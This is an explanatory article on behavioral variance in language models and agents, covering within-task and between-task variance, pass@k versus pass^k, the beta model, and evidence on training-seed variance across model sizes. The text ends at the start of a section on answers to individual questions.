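# Does the behavioral variance of AI models shrink with scale as fast as their mean performance improves?

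## What behavioral variance is and where it comes from

Behavioral variance is the extent to which an AI model behaves differently on occasions that call for the same behavior. It can appear between two runs of one model on the same request, between two wordings of that request, or between two models trained with the same recipe. Researchers mostly judge models by their mean score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers or automatic checks. Two models can both solve 80% of a benchmark even if one solves the same tasks on every run and the other solves a different set each time. A bank or hospital that gives a model one task is affected by the result of that task rather than by the model's average score.

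### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, building the answer one token at a time. An AI agent works the same way, except that some of its text consists of commands, such as running a test or looking up a booking. A surrounding program called a scaffold carries out these commands and feeds the results back to the model. Chance or arbitrary choices enter this process through training, the wording of the prompt and the picking of tokens.

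Developers start with random weights, show the network text in shuffled order, and adjust the weights after each batch to make the actual next token more probable. Different starting weights or a different shuffle produce a different finished network, and the resulting differences are called training-seed variance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across runs, apart from two outliers at the largest size, but the runs often disagreed on individual questions. Their agreement settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Models this small get many questions wrong, which leaves them a lot of room to disagree, so the figure may not apply to large models.

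The prompt enters the model's calculation token by token, so two wordings of the same request set off different calculations. Any resulting difference in the output is prompt variance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI travel agent that books the right flight for a customer who writes "departing Friday morning" and the wrong one for a customer who writes "leaving on Friday AM". The difference comes from the wording the customer happened to use, not from a random draw. Such a comparison is fair only if both wordings ask for the same thing, so Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires prompt variants to keep the task, benchmark content, answer format and scoring constant. Messing treats wording as a separate component of variance, alongside the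 choice of test item and the repetition of a run.

Sampling variance comes from how tokens are picked. The program usually draws each token at random according to the listed probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, an early difference can grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 attempts by coding agents at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. Repeated attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended in different solution strategies. Scores still varied between runs at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most likely token. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab: servers process requests in batches whose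 size changes with the load. Batch size affects the rounding in the arithmetic, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and both training and sampling use such generators. A figure for "seed variance" therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing which generator the seed started, if it started any. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the spread in scores among ten models of 7 billion parameters that differ only in their starting weights. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the spread in scores when one finished model answers the same questions 20 times. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) lists the seeds 42, 2024 and 2025 for runs at temperature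 zero, where the numbers only label three repetitions. Outside researchers often cannot set a seed, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek offer no such setting in their public interfaces, according to *ReasonBENCH* (2025).

### Success probability and the two parts of variance

If a model is run on task i many times with the same weights, prompt and settings, the share of successful runs approaches a fixed number, the per-task success probability p_i. The mean score is the average of p_i over all tasks in the benchmark. A published score is an estimate of that average, often from a single run per task.

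One run on task i either succeeds (1) or fails (0), and the variance of such an outcome is p_i(1 − p_i). That quantity is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when success is a coin toss. Its average over all tasks is the within-task variance. The between-task variance, Var(p_i), measures how much the success probability differs from one task to another. A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, connects both to the mean score:

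mean(1 − mean) = E[p_i(1 − p_i)] + Var(p_i)

Here E is the average over tasks. The left side is the variance of a single outcome when the model runs once on a randomly chosen task. The two sides are equal because the within-task term equals mean − E[p_i²], the between-task term equals E[p_i²] − mean², and the E[p_i²] terms cancel when added.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this decomposition to language models and worked through the case in which success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The mean is then 0.5 and the total variance 1/4, of which 1/6 lies within tasks and 1/12 between them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that a U-shaped curve fits the success probabilities on real benchmarks well, with many tasks near 0 or 1 and fewer in the middle. Under Wang's particular curve, half of the total variance lies within tasks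 and half between them.

The left side of the identity depends only on the mean, so two models with the same mean score have the same total variance and can differ only in how it is divided. Raising the mean from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the total variance from 0.16 to 0.09, whether or not the model has become more consistent on the tasks where its results used to vary.

The success probability p_i is specific to one trained model and one wording of the task. Retraining the model or rewording the task can change p_i, so training-seed variance and prompt variance add to the within-task variance seen across repeated runs. Sampling draws are independent across tasks, so good and bad luck largely cancel in a mean over many tasks. A training seed affects all tasks at once, as Wang points out, so its effects need not cancel, and one unlucky training run can lower the score on a whole benchmark.

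### Two agents with the same mean score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 80 and fails the other 20, while Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8. Both have a mean score of 0.80, so a leaderboard would rank them equally.

Pass@k and pass^k can distinguish models that have the same mean score. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, both averaged over tasks. If p_i is the probability that a run on task i succeeds, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k and pass^k is the average of p_i^k. When k = 1, both equal the mean score.

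| Quantity | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 1 on 80 tasks, 0 on 20 | 0.8 on all 100 |
| Mean score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Within-task variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Between-task variance | 0.16 | 0 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

In five runs of the benchmark, agent A solved 80 tasks every time. Agent B solved about 33 every time and failed each of the other 67 or so at least once.

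A user can plan around agent A because its past results predict its future ones. One round of testing shows which 20 tasks it cannot do, and the user can give those tasks to a person or improve the agent on them, and leave the rest alone. Testing cannot produce such a list for agent B, because even a task it has completed five times fails on the sixth attempt with probability 0.2. The user's only protection is to check every result. Rabanser and colleagues similarly consider an agent with 60% accuracy far more manageable if its successes fall on a fixed subset of tasks. They also describe an airline agent that approves a refund request in three attempts out of five and denies the identical request in the other two. Customers in the same position then get different treatment, and the airline may face complaints and possibly lawsuits.

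AI models can vary widely between runs or fail consistently, sometimes on the same task. On an expense-reimbursement job in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, the model Qwen earned 0.80 of the available credit in one run and 0.10 in another, while the model Doubao earned 0.10 in all three runs. A manager could decide sooner what to do about Doubao because its results were consistent, though three runs of one job prove little about either model.

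Agent A's advantage holds only for tasks that recur or that the user can recognize as a familiar kind. On a wholly new task drawn from the same pool, both agents succeed with probability 0.8, and the user knows no more about one than about the other. Where checking is easy and failure is harmless, agent B is the better tool. A programmer with good automatic tests can run it five times and keep whatever passes, which gets nearly every task done, whereas agent A will never solve the 20 tasks it fails, however often it tries. Pass@k was already in use for code generation, where tests can pick out the good attempt. Customer service offers no such filter, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers, introduced pass^k.

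To estimate a task's contribution to pass^k from c successes in n runs, Yao and colleagues divide the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. For k = 5, eight successes in ten runs give 56/252, or 0.22. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the fifth power gives 0.33. This simpler method overestimates on average, because raising a noisy success rate to a high power increases the high estimates more than it lowers the low ones.

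A second shortcut, estimating pass^k by raising a benchmark's mean score to the power k, errs in the other direction. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and so has about a 42% chance of passing three in a row. That is right for a single task, or for an agent like B whose success probability is the same on every task. Applied to a benchmark's mean score, the calculation gives the lowest possible pass^k, because any variation in success probability between tasks raises it. An agent of type A with a mean of 75% would have a pass^3 of 75%.

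The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested lie between the extremes. The open-weight model Devstral-2 had a mean score of 63.5%. With that mean, pass^5 would be 63.5% for a type A agent and about 10% for a type B agent; the measured value was 49.1%. DeepSWE, a smaller model in a different scaffold, had a mean of 34.4%, so its pass^5 would be 34.4% under type A and 0.5% under type B; the measured value was 15.5%. Both agents therefore solve a large group of problems reliably and solve others only by chance, and the second group is proportionally larger for DeepSWE.

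### Behavioral variance and benchmark noise

A benchmark score would be uncertain even if the model always gave the same answers, because the benchmark's tasks are a sample of those its makers might have written, and another sample would have given a different score. In Wang's example, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, another answers 52, and both would give the same answers if asked again. The two-question gap is still no evidence that the second model is better, because the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of about five questions. Statisticians call this sampling error, but the term "benchmark noise" avoids confusion with the sampling of tokens.

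The standard error of a benchmark score is easily confused with behavioral variance, as the two agents show. Miller gives the standard error of a pass-or-fail score as the square root of mean(1 − mean)/n, where n is the number of tasks. For both agents on 100 tasks, this is 4 percentage points. Agent A scores exactly 80 every time the same benchmark is rerun, so all of its error comes from the choice of tasks, whereas all of agent B's comes from random variation between runs. The usual error bar is the same for both, so a user can't tell from it which agent they have.

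Testing on more tasks shrinks the error bar for either agent without changing how either behaves. Running each task more times reduces only the part of the error that comes from within-task variance. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are evenly spread, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the score estimate by a third and answering four times cuts it by half, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds.

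Madaan and colleagues compared training-seed variance with benchmark noise. On COPA, a 100-question test of everyday cause and effect, the standard deviation among their ten retrained models was 2.15 points, while the 95% confidence interval for any one model was about ±8.3 points (a standard error of 4.2). On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test with 10,042 questions, the standard deviation was 0.21 points and the confidence interval was ±0.93. Both were much smaller on the longer test, although the ten models were the same.

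So the spread of scores between runs depends on the length of the benchmark as well as on the model. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw double-digit swings on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems in which a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a benchmark with 10,000 tasks, agent B would score within about a point of 80% in almost every run, even though each of its answers would be as uncertain as before. Only repeated results on the same tasks can show whether a model behaves consistently, because a steady overall score is no evidence that it does.

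### The question of scale

There are two views on whether behavioral variance shrinks as fast as the mean score improves when models grow in scale, meaning in parameters or training computation. One is that more capable models are also more reliable. This must be true at the limit, since a model that solves everything has no variance left, and the comparison of Devstral-2 with DeepSWE fits the idea that stronger models are already steadier well short of perfection. The other view is that reliability improves more slowly than ability. Rabanser and colleagues accept the point about the limit but call it "practically vacuous" for current agents, which remain far from perfect on realistic tasks. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026 and found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. However, that trend tracks release date rather than size,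 and their reliability score also covers how well a model predicts its own success and how well it handles broken tools. When they compared models by size, the larger ones generally did better on those two measures, but smaller models were often as consistent from run to run, or more so. People can accept the same data and still disagree about whether variance shrinks as fast as the mean improves, because the rate of improvement depends on which quantity they measure.

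## What it means for variance to shrink as fast as the mean improves

The question can be made precise in several ways, which give different answers. Suppose a model's mean score rises from 50% to 99% and its pattern of successes otherwise stays the same, in a sense that the beta model below defines. Its error rate, the share of runs that fail, falls 50-fold. Its within-task variance falls about 25-fold, and the standard deviation, the square root of that variance, falls only about 5-fold. Variance as a share of total error doubles. Depending on the figure chosen, one could conclude that variance nearly keeps pace with the mean, lags far behind it or gets worse.

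"As fast as the mean improves" is best read as "as fast as the error rate falls", because a mean score of 50% can at most double, even if the error rate keeps falling by factors of ten.

### The mean limits the variance

Total variance for right-or-wrong outcomes is mean × (1 − mean). Within-task variance is one of its two parts, so it cannot exceed the total. This ceiling is 0.25 at a mean of 50%, 0.0475 at 5% or 95%, and zero at 0% or 100%. A model that fails every task on every run therefore has no variance and counts as perfectly consistent. Its variance rises when it starts to succeed occasionally.

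The same hump appears when the wording of a question varies instead of the run. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested roughly twenty models on the same questions in several equivalent wordings and counted the "brittle" questions, which a model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others. On SimpleQA, which asks obscure factual questions, the median model scored 2.9% and only 6% of questions were brittle. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the median score was 49% and 55% of questions were brittle. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, the median score was 94% and about 20% were brittle. These benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, but the pattern is what we would expect from the ceiling.

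Variance can therefore rise even as models get much better. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool-use tasks. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o averaged 6.6% and GPT-5 averaged 44.2%. Their figures imply that within-task variance roughly doubled, from 0.043 for GPT-4o to 0.091 for GPT-5.

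A model can be far below the ceiling. Agent A is the extreme case, and results on some real benchmarks tend in the same direction. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites repeated coding tests in which the usual error bar was about twice as wide as it should have been for a fixed set of problems. This implies that within-task variance was roughly a quarter of the total.

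The variance discussed so far depends only on whether a model succeeds or fails, not on which wrong answer it gives. A weak model that gives a different wrong answer on every run therefore has zero outcome variance, even though its answers are inconsistent.

### The beta model

A simple model separates the effect of the mean from everything else. Assume that the success probabilities p_i follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). Its mean is μ = a/(a + b), and its concentration, s = a + b, measures how tightly the success probabilities cluster around that mean. The average of p² under this distribution is μ(μs + 1)/(s + 1). Putting it into the two terms of the law of total variance gives:

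within-task variance = μ(1 − μ) × s/(s + 1)

between-task variance = μ(1 − μ) × 1/(s + 1)

The mean fixes the total, and s fixes how it splits.

If s stays the same, both parts shrink in proportion to μ(1 − μ). That product is 0.25 at a mean of 50% and 0.0099 at 99%, so variance falls 25-fold and standard deviation 5-fold, while error falls 50-fold. The twofold difference between error and variance arises because the factor μ rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The difference is smaller near the top of the scale. From 90% to 99%, error falls 10-fold and variance 9.1-fold; from 99% to 99.9%, error falls 10-fold and variance 9.9-fold. The standard deviation still falls more slowly than error because it is the square root of the variance, so each further tenfold cut in error reduces it only about threefold.

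Researchers use this family because a small s reproduces the U-shape that Wang found in real success probabilities. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits a beta distribution to each model's results on 57 problems. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) found that the distribution of the number of correct verdicts from a panel of AI judges had peaks at both ends, whereas a single shared success probability would give one peak.

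The fit is worse where success is rare. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied small models on mathematics problems and attempts to jailbreak larger models. In most cases the highest success rate on any item was about 0.01 or 0.1, so they needed a third parameter to rescale the curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps that parameter. The two variance formulas still hold when the fit is poor, because one can choose s to match the observed split whatever the success probabilities are, and s then summarizes that split.

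### What a change in s would mean

When s is close to 0, almost every task has a success probability near 0 or 1, as with agent A. When s is very large, every task has nearly the same probability, as with agent B. Miller's example of evenly spread probabilities has s = 2, and the even split under Wang's curve has s = 1.

If s falls as models grow, success depends more on the task and less on luck than the higher mean alone would imply. If s rises, luck accounts for a larger part of the remaining variance. The difference matters when a model is used repeatedly. At a mean of 99%, pass^100 is about 95% when s = 1, but 37% when every task has a success probability of 0.99.

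Mustahsan and colleagues report the intraclass correlation, which is between-task variance divided by total variance and equals 1/(s + 1) in the beta model. In their illustration, two agents both score 73%, but one has a correlation of 0.66 (s of about 0.5) and the other 0.30 (s of about 2.3). The second agent has twice the within-task variance of the first.

On the hardest GAIA questions, the correlation rose from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5, so s fell from about 2.3 to 0.6. The variance doubled, but the ceiling rose fourfold, so GPT-5 was steadier than its mean alone would suggest. The evidence is thin because GPT-4o averaged fewer than two correct answers per pass through the 26 questions, and the comparison is between generations of models rather than sizes.

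The same researchers advise trusting an accuracy gain only if the intraclass correlation also rises. That seems too strict, because a model that went from 50% to 99% accuracy with s unchanged would fail the test.

The value of s also depends on which sources of variation are measured. A researcher who changes the wording as well as repeating the run will usually measure a larger s for the same model, because rewording adds to the within-task variation.

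### The candidate measures compared

The table shows each measure for a hypothetical model with s = 1 whose mean rises from 50% to 99%. For the flip rate and the entropy, each task has one right and one wrong answer.

| Measure | At 50% | At 99% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.50 | 0.01 | falls 50-fold |
| Within-task variance | 0.125 | 0.0050 | falls 25-fold |
| Standard deviation | 0.35 | 0.070 | falls 5-fold |
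| Flip rate | 0.18 | 0.0069 | falls 26-fold |
| Answer entropy (natural logs) | 0.39 | 0.016 | falls 24-fold |
| pass@5 minus pass^5 | 0.51 | 0.021 | falls 25-fold |
| Variance as a share of error | 0.25 | 0.495 | doubles |
| Variance divided by its maximum at that mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

Absolute variance must approach zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so a drop in variance is not evidence that a model has become steadier for its level of ability.

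The standard deviation also goes to zero, but how fast depends on what is varying. Studies of rewording often report the standard deviation of the whole benchmark score across prompts. If a new wording changes results on scattered, unrelated tasks, this standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the within-task variance and falls 5-fold as the success rate rises from 50% to 99%. If the wording makes every task slightly easier or harder, the standard deviation can fall much faster. For example, a wording that multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 on every task raises a model with a 50% chance of success on each task to 60%, but raises a model at 99% only to 99.3%, which is about 30 times less.

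The flip rate and answer entropy compare a model's answers with one another, not with the correct answer. Entropy is −Σ q log q, where q is the share of runs that give each answer; it is zero when the model always gives the same answer and grows as answers spread out. Near 100% accuracy, the most common answer is nearly always right, so almost every flip is an error and the flip rate cannot exceed the error rate. Weak models may spread their answers over many wrong ones, so flip rate and entropy can fall steadily from the weakest model to the strongest while outcome variance on the same data rises and then falls. Entropy also gives more weight to rare deviations, so for a model with the same success probability on every task, a rise in that probability from 50% to 99% cuts entropy only 12-fold.

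The gap between pass@k and pass^k is another form of within-task variance. For k = 2, the gap is exactly twice the within-task variance, which follows from Faghih and colleagues' identity that pass@2 and pass^2 add up to twice the mean. The gap closes as accuracy approaches 100%, but it closes later when k is large, because a task with a small failure probability q adds about kq to the gap. A model that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a gap of under 5 points at k = 5 and of 63 points at k = 100. A study can therefore report a small or a large reliability gap for the same model, depending on the k it uses.

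Variance as a share of error rises as the mean improves, the opposite of the other measures. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, its squared error splits into a systematic part, (1 − p)², and a variance part, p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the variance share is p. When a model solves a task nine times in ten, 90% of its error on that task is variance. Over a whole benchmark the share is μs/(s + 1), which also rises with the mean.

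Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, called this share error-incoherence. They calculated it from squared error for coding tasks and used a logarithmic version for multiple-choice questions. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested the logarithmic version on invented answers. A model that gave the right answer in eight of nine runs scored 1.000, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer in eight of nine scored 0.125. This measure therefore rises by default as models improve, and researchers dispute how much of the published trend this default rise explains.

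Variance divided by its maximum at the same mean is s/(s + 1), or one minus the intraclass correlation. It is the only measure in the table that doesn't depend on the mean, so it is the best one for comparing models of unequal ability. Rabanser and colleagues instead divide by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any mean, so their consistency score is nearly perfect when the mean is close to either 0% or 100%.

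### A test for a real lag

In the beta formula, within-task variance is the product of the error rate (1 − μ), the mean μ, and the share s/(s + 1). If error falls faster than variance, then μ, the share, or both must have risen. The mean necessarily rises when error falls, because the two add up to 1. The lag is real if the share also rises with scale when the tasks, number of runs and settings are held constant.

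Results from Faghih and colleagues on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, show why the correction matters. Averaged over nine steps from one model to the next larger one in the same family, the error rate across wordings fell by a quarter, from 32.3% to 24.1%. The gap between succeeding under at least one of five wordings and succeeding under all five fell by an eighth, from 33.4 points to 29.2. Without the correction, reliability seems to have improved half as fast as the mean. A beta distribution with s = 0.59 reproduces the starting figures, and if s stays there while the mean rises, the gap falls to 28.0 points. The observed gap is about one point larger than that, which is too little to count as evidence of a lag without error bars on these averages.

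With results from many model sizes, one can compare how fast error and variance fall. A quantity that falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in training computation forms a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, and a steeper line means a faster fall. If a hundredfold increase in computation cuts error 10-fold and variance 5-fold, for example, the slopes are −0.5 and −0.35, so variance shrinks more slowly than error.

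The comparison has to use variance, because the standard deviation is its square root and so has half the slope on a log scale. It works best when the mean, μ, is above about 90%. At lower means, the rise in μ flattens the variance line, and below 50% variance can rise while error falls. A study that includes models with these lower means needs to divide the variance by μ(1 − μ) before fitting any slopes.

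Within-task variance cannot shrink more slowly than the error rate forever, because it can never exceed the error rate. In the table's model, variance starts at a quarter of the error rate, so the ratio of variance to error can grow by at most a factor of four. The rise in μ alone accounts for a factor of two. Once all remaining error is variance, the two shrink at the same rate.

Hägele and colleagues instead compare slopes fitted separately to variance and systematic error. Variance can fall more slowly than systematic error indefinitely, because systematic error can keep shrinking towards zero. When this happens, the remaining failures become more random, but the number of failures, including random ones, can still fall steadily.

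### How benchmarks imitate or hide a lag

As the best models come close to solving all of a benchmark, the absolute measures shrink whatever happens to s, which can hide a lag. The corrected measure also becomes hard to estimate, because on 100 tasks at a mean of 99%, all the failures may come from one or two tasks. A task that fails once in a hundred runs also has a 95% chance of passing five runs in a row and looking perfectly steady. Faghih and colleagues treat their brittle shares as lower bounds, because testing more wordings could only reveal more brittle questions.

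When models saturate a benchmark, researchers write harder tasks, which can make variance seem to shrink more slowly than it does. If a model scores 95% on the old benchmark and 40% on its replacement, its maximum possible variance rises from 0.0475 to 0.24, although the model hasn't changed. A chart that joins successive benchmarks could therefore show no gain in consistency over years of real improvement. If the replacement is so hard that models score 2%, they all look consistent.

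Rabanser and colleagues expect harder benchmarks to keep arriving, so they expect models to stay well short of perfect accuracy for the foreseeable future. Users may see the same pattern, since people give harder work to better models. But this pattern depends on the tasks changing, so it doesn't show whether variance shrinks more slowly than the mean improves on a fixed set of tasks.

Errors in the answer key mostly hide cases where variance shrinks more slowly than the mean improves. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of tasks, so the model is marked wrong on them in every run. If the model's true error rate falls from 10% to 1%, its measured error rate falls only from 14.5% to 6%, a factor of 2.4. Variance at a fixed s still falls 9-fold, so it appears to shrink far faster than the mean improves. Hägele and colleagues assume that every label is right, so they count a wrong label as a systematic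 error by the model.

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Accuracy was much higher on the clean tasks than on the full set, but consistency was not reliably better. This is what one would expect if the faulty tasks mainly added failures that recur on every run.

Ambiguous tasks have the opposite effect. Graham and colleagues point out that even a coherent model may give conflicting answers when a question has several reasonable readings. Suppose 2% of tasks are ambiguous and the model's reading matches the answer key half the time. A model that makes no other errors then scores 99% with a within-task variance of 0.005, the same as the table's model at that mean. Someone has to read the failed tasks to tell whether a model is flawless on a slightly ambiguous benchmark or still unreliable, because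 both can produce the same scores.

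## Variance between training runs

Researchers measure training-seed variance by training the same recipe several times, changing only the starting weights, the data order, or both. They can compare the resulting models' loss, average benchmark scores, or answers to individual questions. Loss is the quantity that training minimizes, and it is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Retrained models usually have almost the same loss and similar average scores, but they can disagree on many individual questions.

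The spread in loss between training runs seems to depend little on which source of randomness changes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared sets of five 300-million-parameter models. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add and the last figure would be about 0.0105. A small disturbance of either kind seems enough to produce most of the spread.

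Few developers can afford to train a large model repeatedly just to measure how much the results vary. For PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues retrained only models of up to 410 million parameters because they had limited computing power, although the Pythia family of open models goes up to 12 billion. According to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), recent comparisons of training methods at 1 to 8 billion parameters used a single run per method. *ReScraper* (2026) measured seed variance only on its smallest model, which has 400 million parameters, and describes this as common practice. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the largest ones in use.

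### The prediction from wide networks

The main theory of this variance dates from 2019 to 2021 and concerns networks much simpler than today's language models. A layer's output is a sum of contributions from many neurons, each with random starting weights. In a wider layer, which has more neurons, the random parts cancel more completely, so networks with different starting weights end up computing more similar functions.

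Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, calculated that the typical distance between one network's output and the average over many starting weights shrinks as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of parameters. Variance is the square of that distance, so it shrinks as N^(−1/2). At a fixed number of layers, N grows with the square of the width, which makes the variance proportional to 1/width.

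Geiger and colleagues tested the theory on networks that sort handwritten digits into odd and even. Test error kept falling slowly as the networks grew beyond the size needed to fit all the training data. When they averaged the outputs of 20 separately trained networks, the error was nearly the same at every size above that point. Larger networks did better in this experiment mainly because they varied less between training runs.

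The calculation assumed that a network's internal features barely change during training, which is unrealistic for a language model. However, *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) found that variance fell with width at the same rate in networks that do learn features.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) compares this result with the scaling laws for loss. In the variance-limited regime, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/width, an exponent of 1. In the resolution-limited regime, extra parameters let the network fit finer detail in the data, and the published exponents typically lie between 0 and 1. These exponents are for parameters rather than width, so the comparable variance-limited exponent is 0.5.

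Published exponents for language models are lower than that. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls with parameters with an exponent of about 0.076. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) subtracted an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach and found an exponent of 0.34 for the part of the loss that depends on model size. If the theory held for language models, training-seed variance would shrink faster than loss. With ten times as many parameters, output variance would fall 3.2-fold, the part of the loss that depends on model size would fall 2.2-fold, and total loss on Kaplan's fit would fall by 16%.

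There are good reasons to doubt that the 1/width law for variance holds for language models. The law describes networks with more capacity than their data can use. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows, for simpler models, that the variance-limited exponent applies to whichever resource is not the bottleneck. Language models are often limited by size, since larger ones keep doing better. The theory also describes the variance of a numerical output, whereas a multiple-choice answer changes only when the output moves far enough to favor another option.

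In an early test on language models, *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) studied versions of BERT, which developers fine-tune, or train further, for each task. They found, however, that the variation due to fine-tuning increased with model size. After allowing for training noise, the largest version also did worse than a much smaller one on at least 1–4% of individual examples, although its overall accuracy was 2–10% higher.

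### Loss and average scores

Loss varies very little between runs, even in the largest models that researchers have retrained. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a 31.6-billion-parameter model three times each, on a trillion tokens per run. The largest difference in final training loss between two runs was about 0.03% for the smaller model and 0.06% for the larger. Their recipe stores many numbers in 4 bits and rounds some of them at random, which may add variation that ordinary training lacks. At a much smaller scale, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 in the loss of five models with 50 million parameters each.

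Benchmark scores vary more. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, the best and worst of Agrusa and colleagues' three runs were about 3 points apart for both models. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with eight seeds, and accuracy varied by 2–4% between runs. It still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Perplexity, which is calculated from loss, and scores on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag were relatively stable. Averaging over several benchmarks hides much of this variation. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by 0.5 points on the overall average and by 1.6 points on a grammar test.

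| Study | Parameters | Runs | Spread in benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReScraper* | 400 million | 5 | standard deviation of 0.004 on a composite score of 0.154 |
| Allen-Zhu | 1.3 billion | 8 | swings of 2–4% in accuracy |
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale* | 3 billion | 3 | range of 0.5 points on the average, 1.6 on grammar |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | standard deviations of 0.2 to 2.2 points |
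| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 3 | range of about 3 points on MMLU-Pro |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 31.6 billion | 3 | range of about 3 points on MMLU-Pro |

The table can't show whether the spread shrinks with size, because the studies used different benchmarks, training data and statistics. The closest to a fair comparison is between Agrusa and colleagues' two models, which were evaluated on the same tests. The larger model scored higher in all six categories, by 1 point on common sense and by 28 on mathematics. When converted to points, the gap between its best and worst runs was smaller than the 8-billion model's in three categories and larger in the other three. On coding, for example, the gap was about 3.9 points for the larger model and 2.4 for the smaller one. These results don't suggest that variance fell as the mean improved, but three runs are too few to rule it out, and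 the models also differ in design and training data.

Madaan and colleagues followed their ten 7-billion-parameter models through training and found that the spread between them stayed roughly constant as scores rose. They plotted this for three benchmarks, all with final mean scores below 40%. In that range the maximum possible variance rises with the mean, so a constant spread means the models became more consistent with one another for their level of ability. This result concerns longer training, though, and is not direct evidence about larger models.

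Training runs occasionally fail. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among the fifty PolyPythias runs, in which the loss spiked during training and the scores dropped sharply. Statistics calculated from the weights of these two runs became abnormal long before their scores fell, but reliably predicting the final score still required data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Such failures probably add little to the variance that users see, because a developer who notices a spike can go back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

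### Answers to individual questions

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two fine-tuned models that both score 60% but whose predictions overlap on only 20% of the examples.

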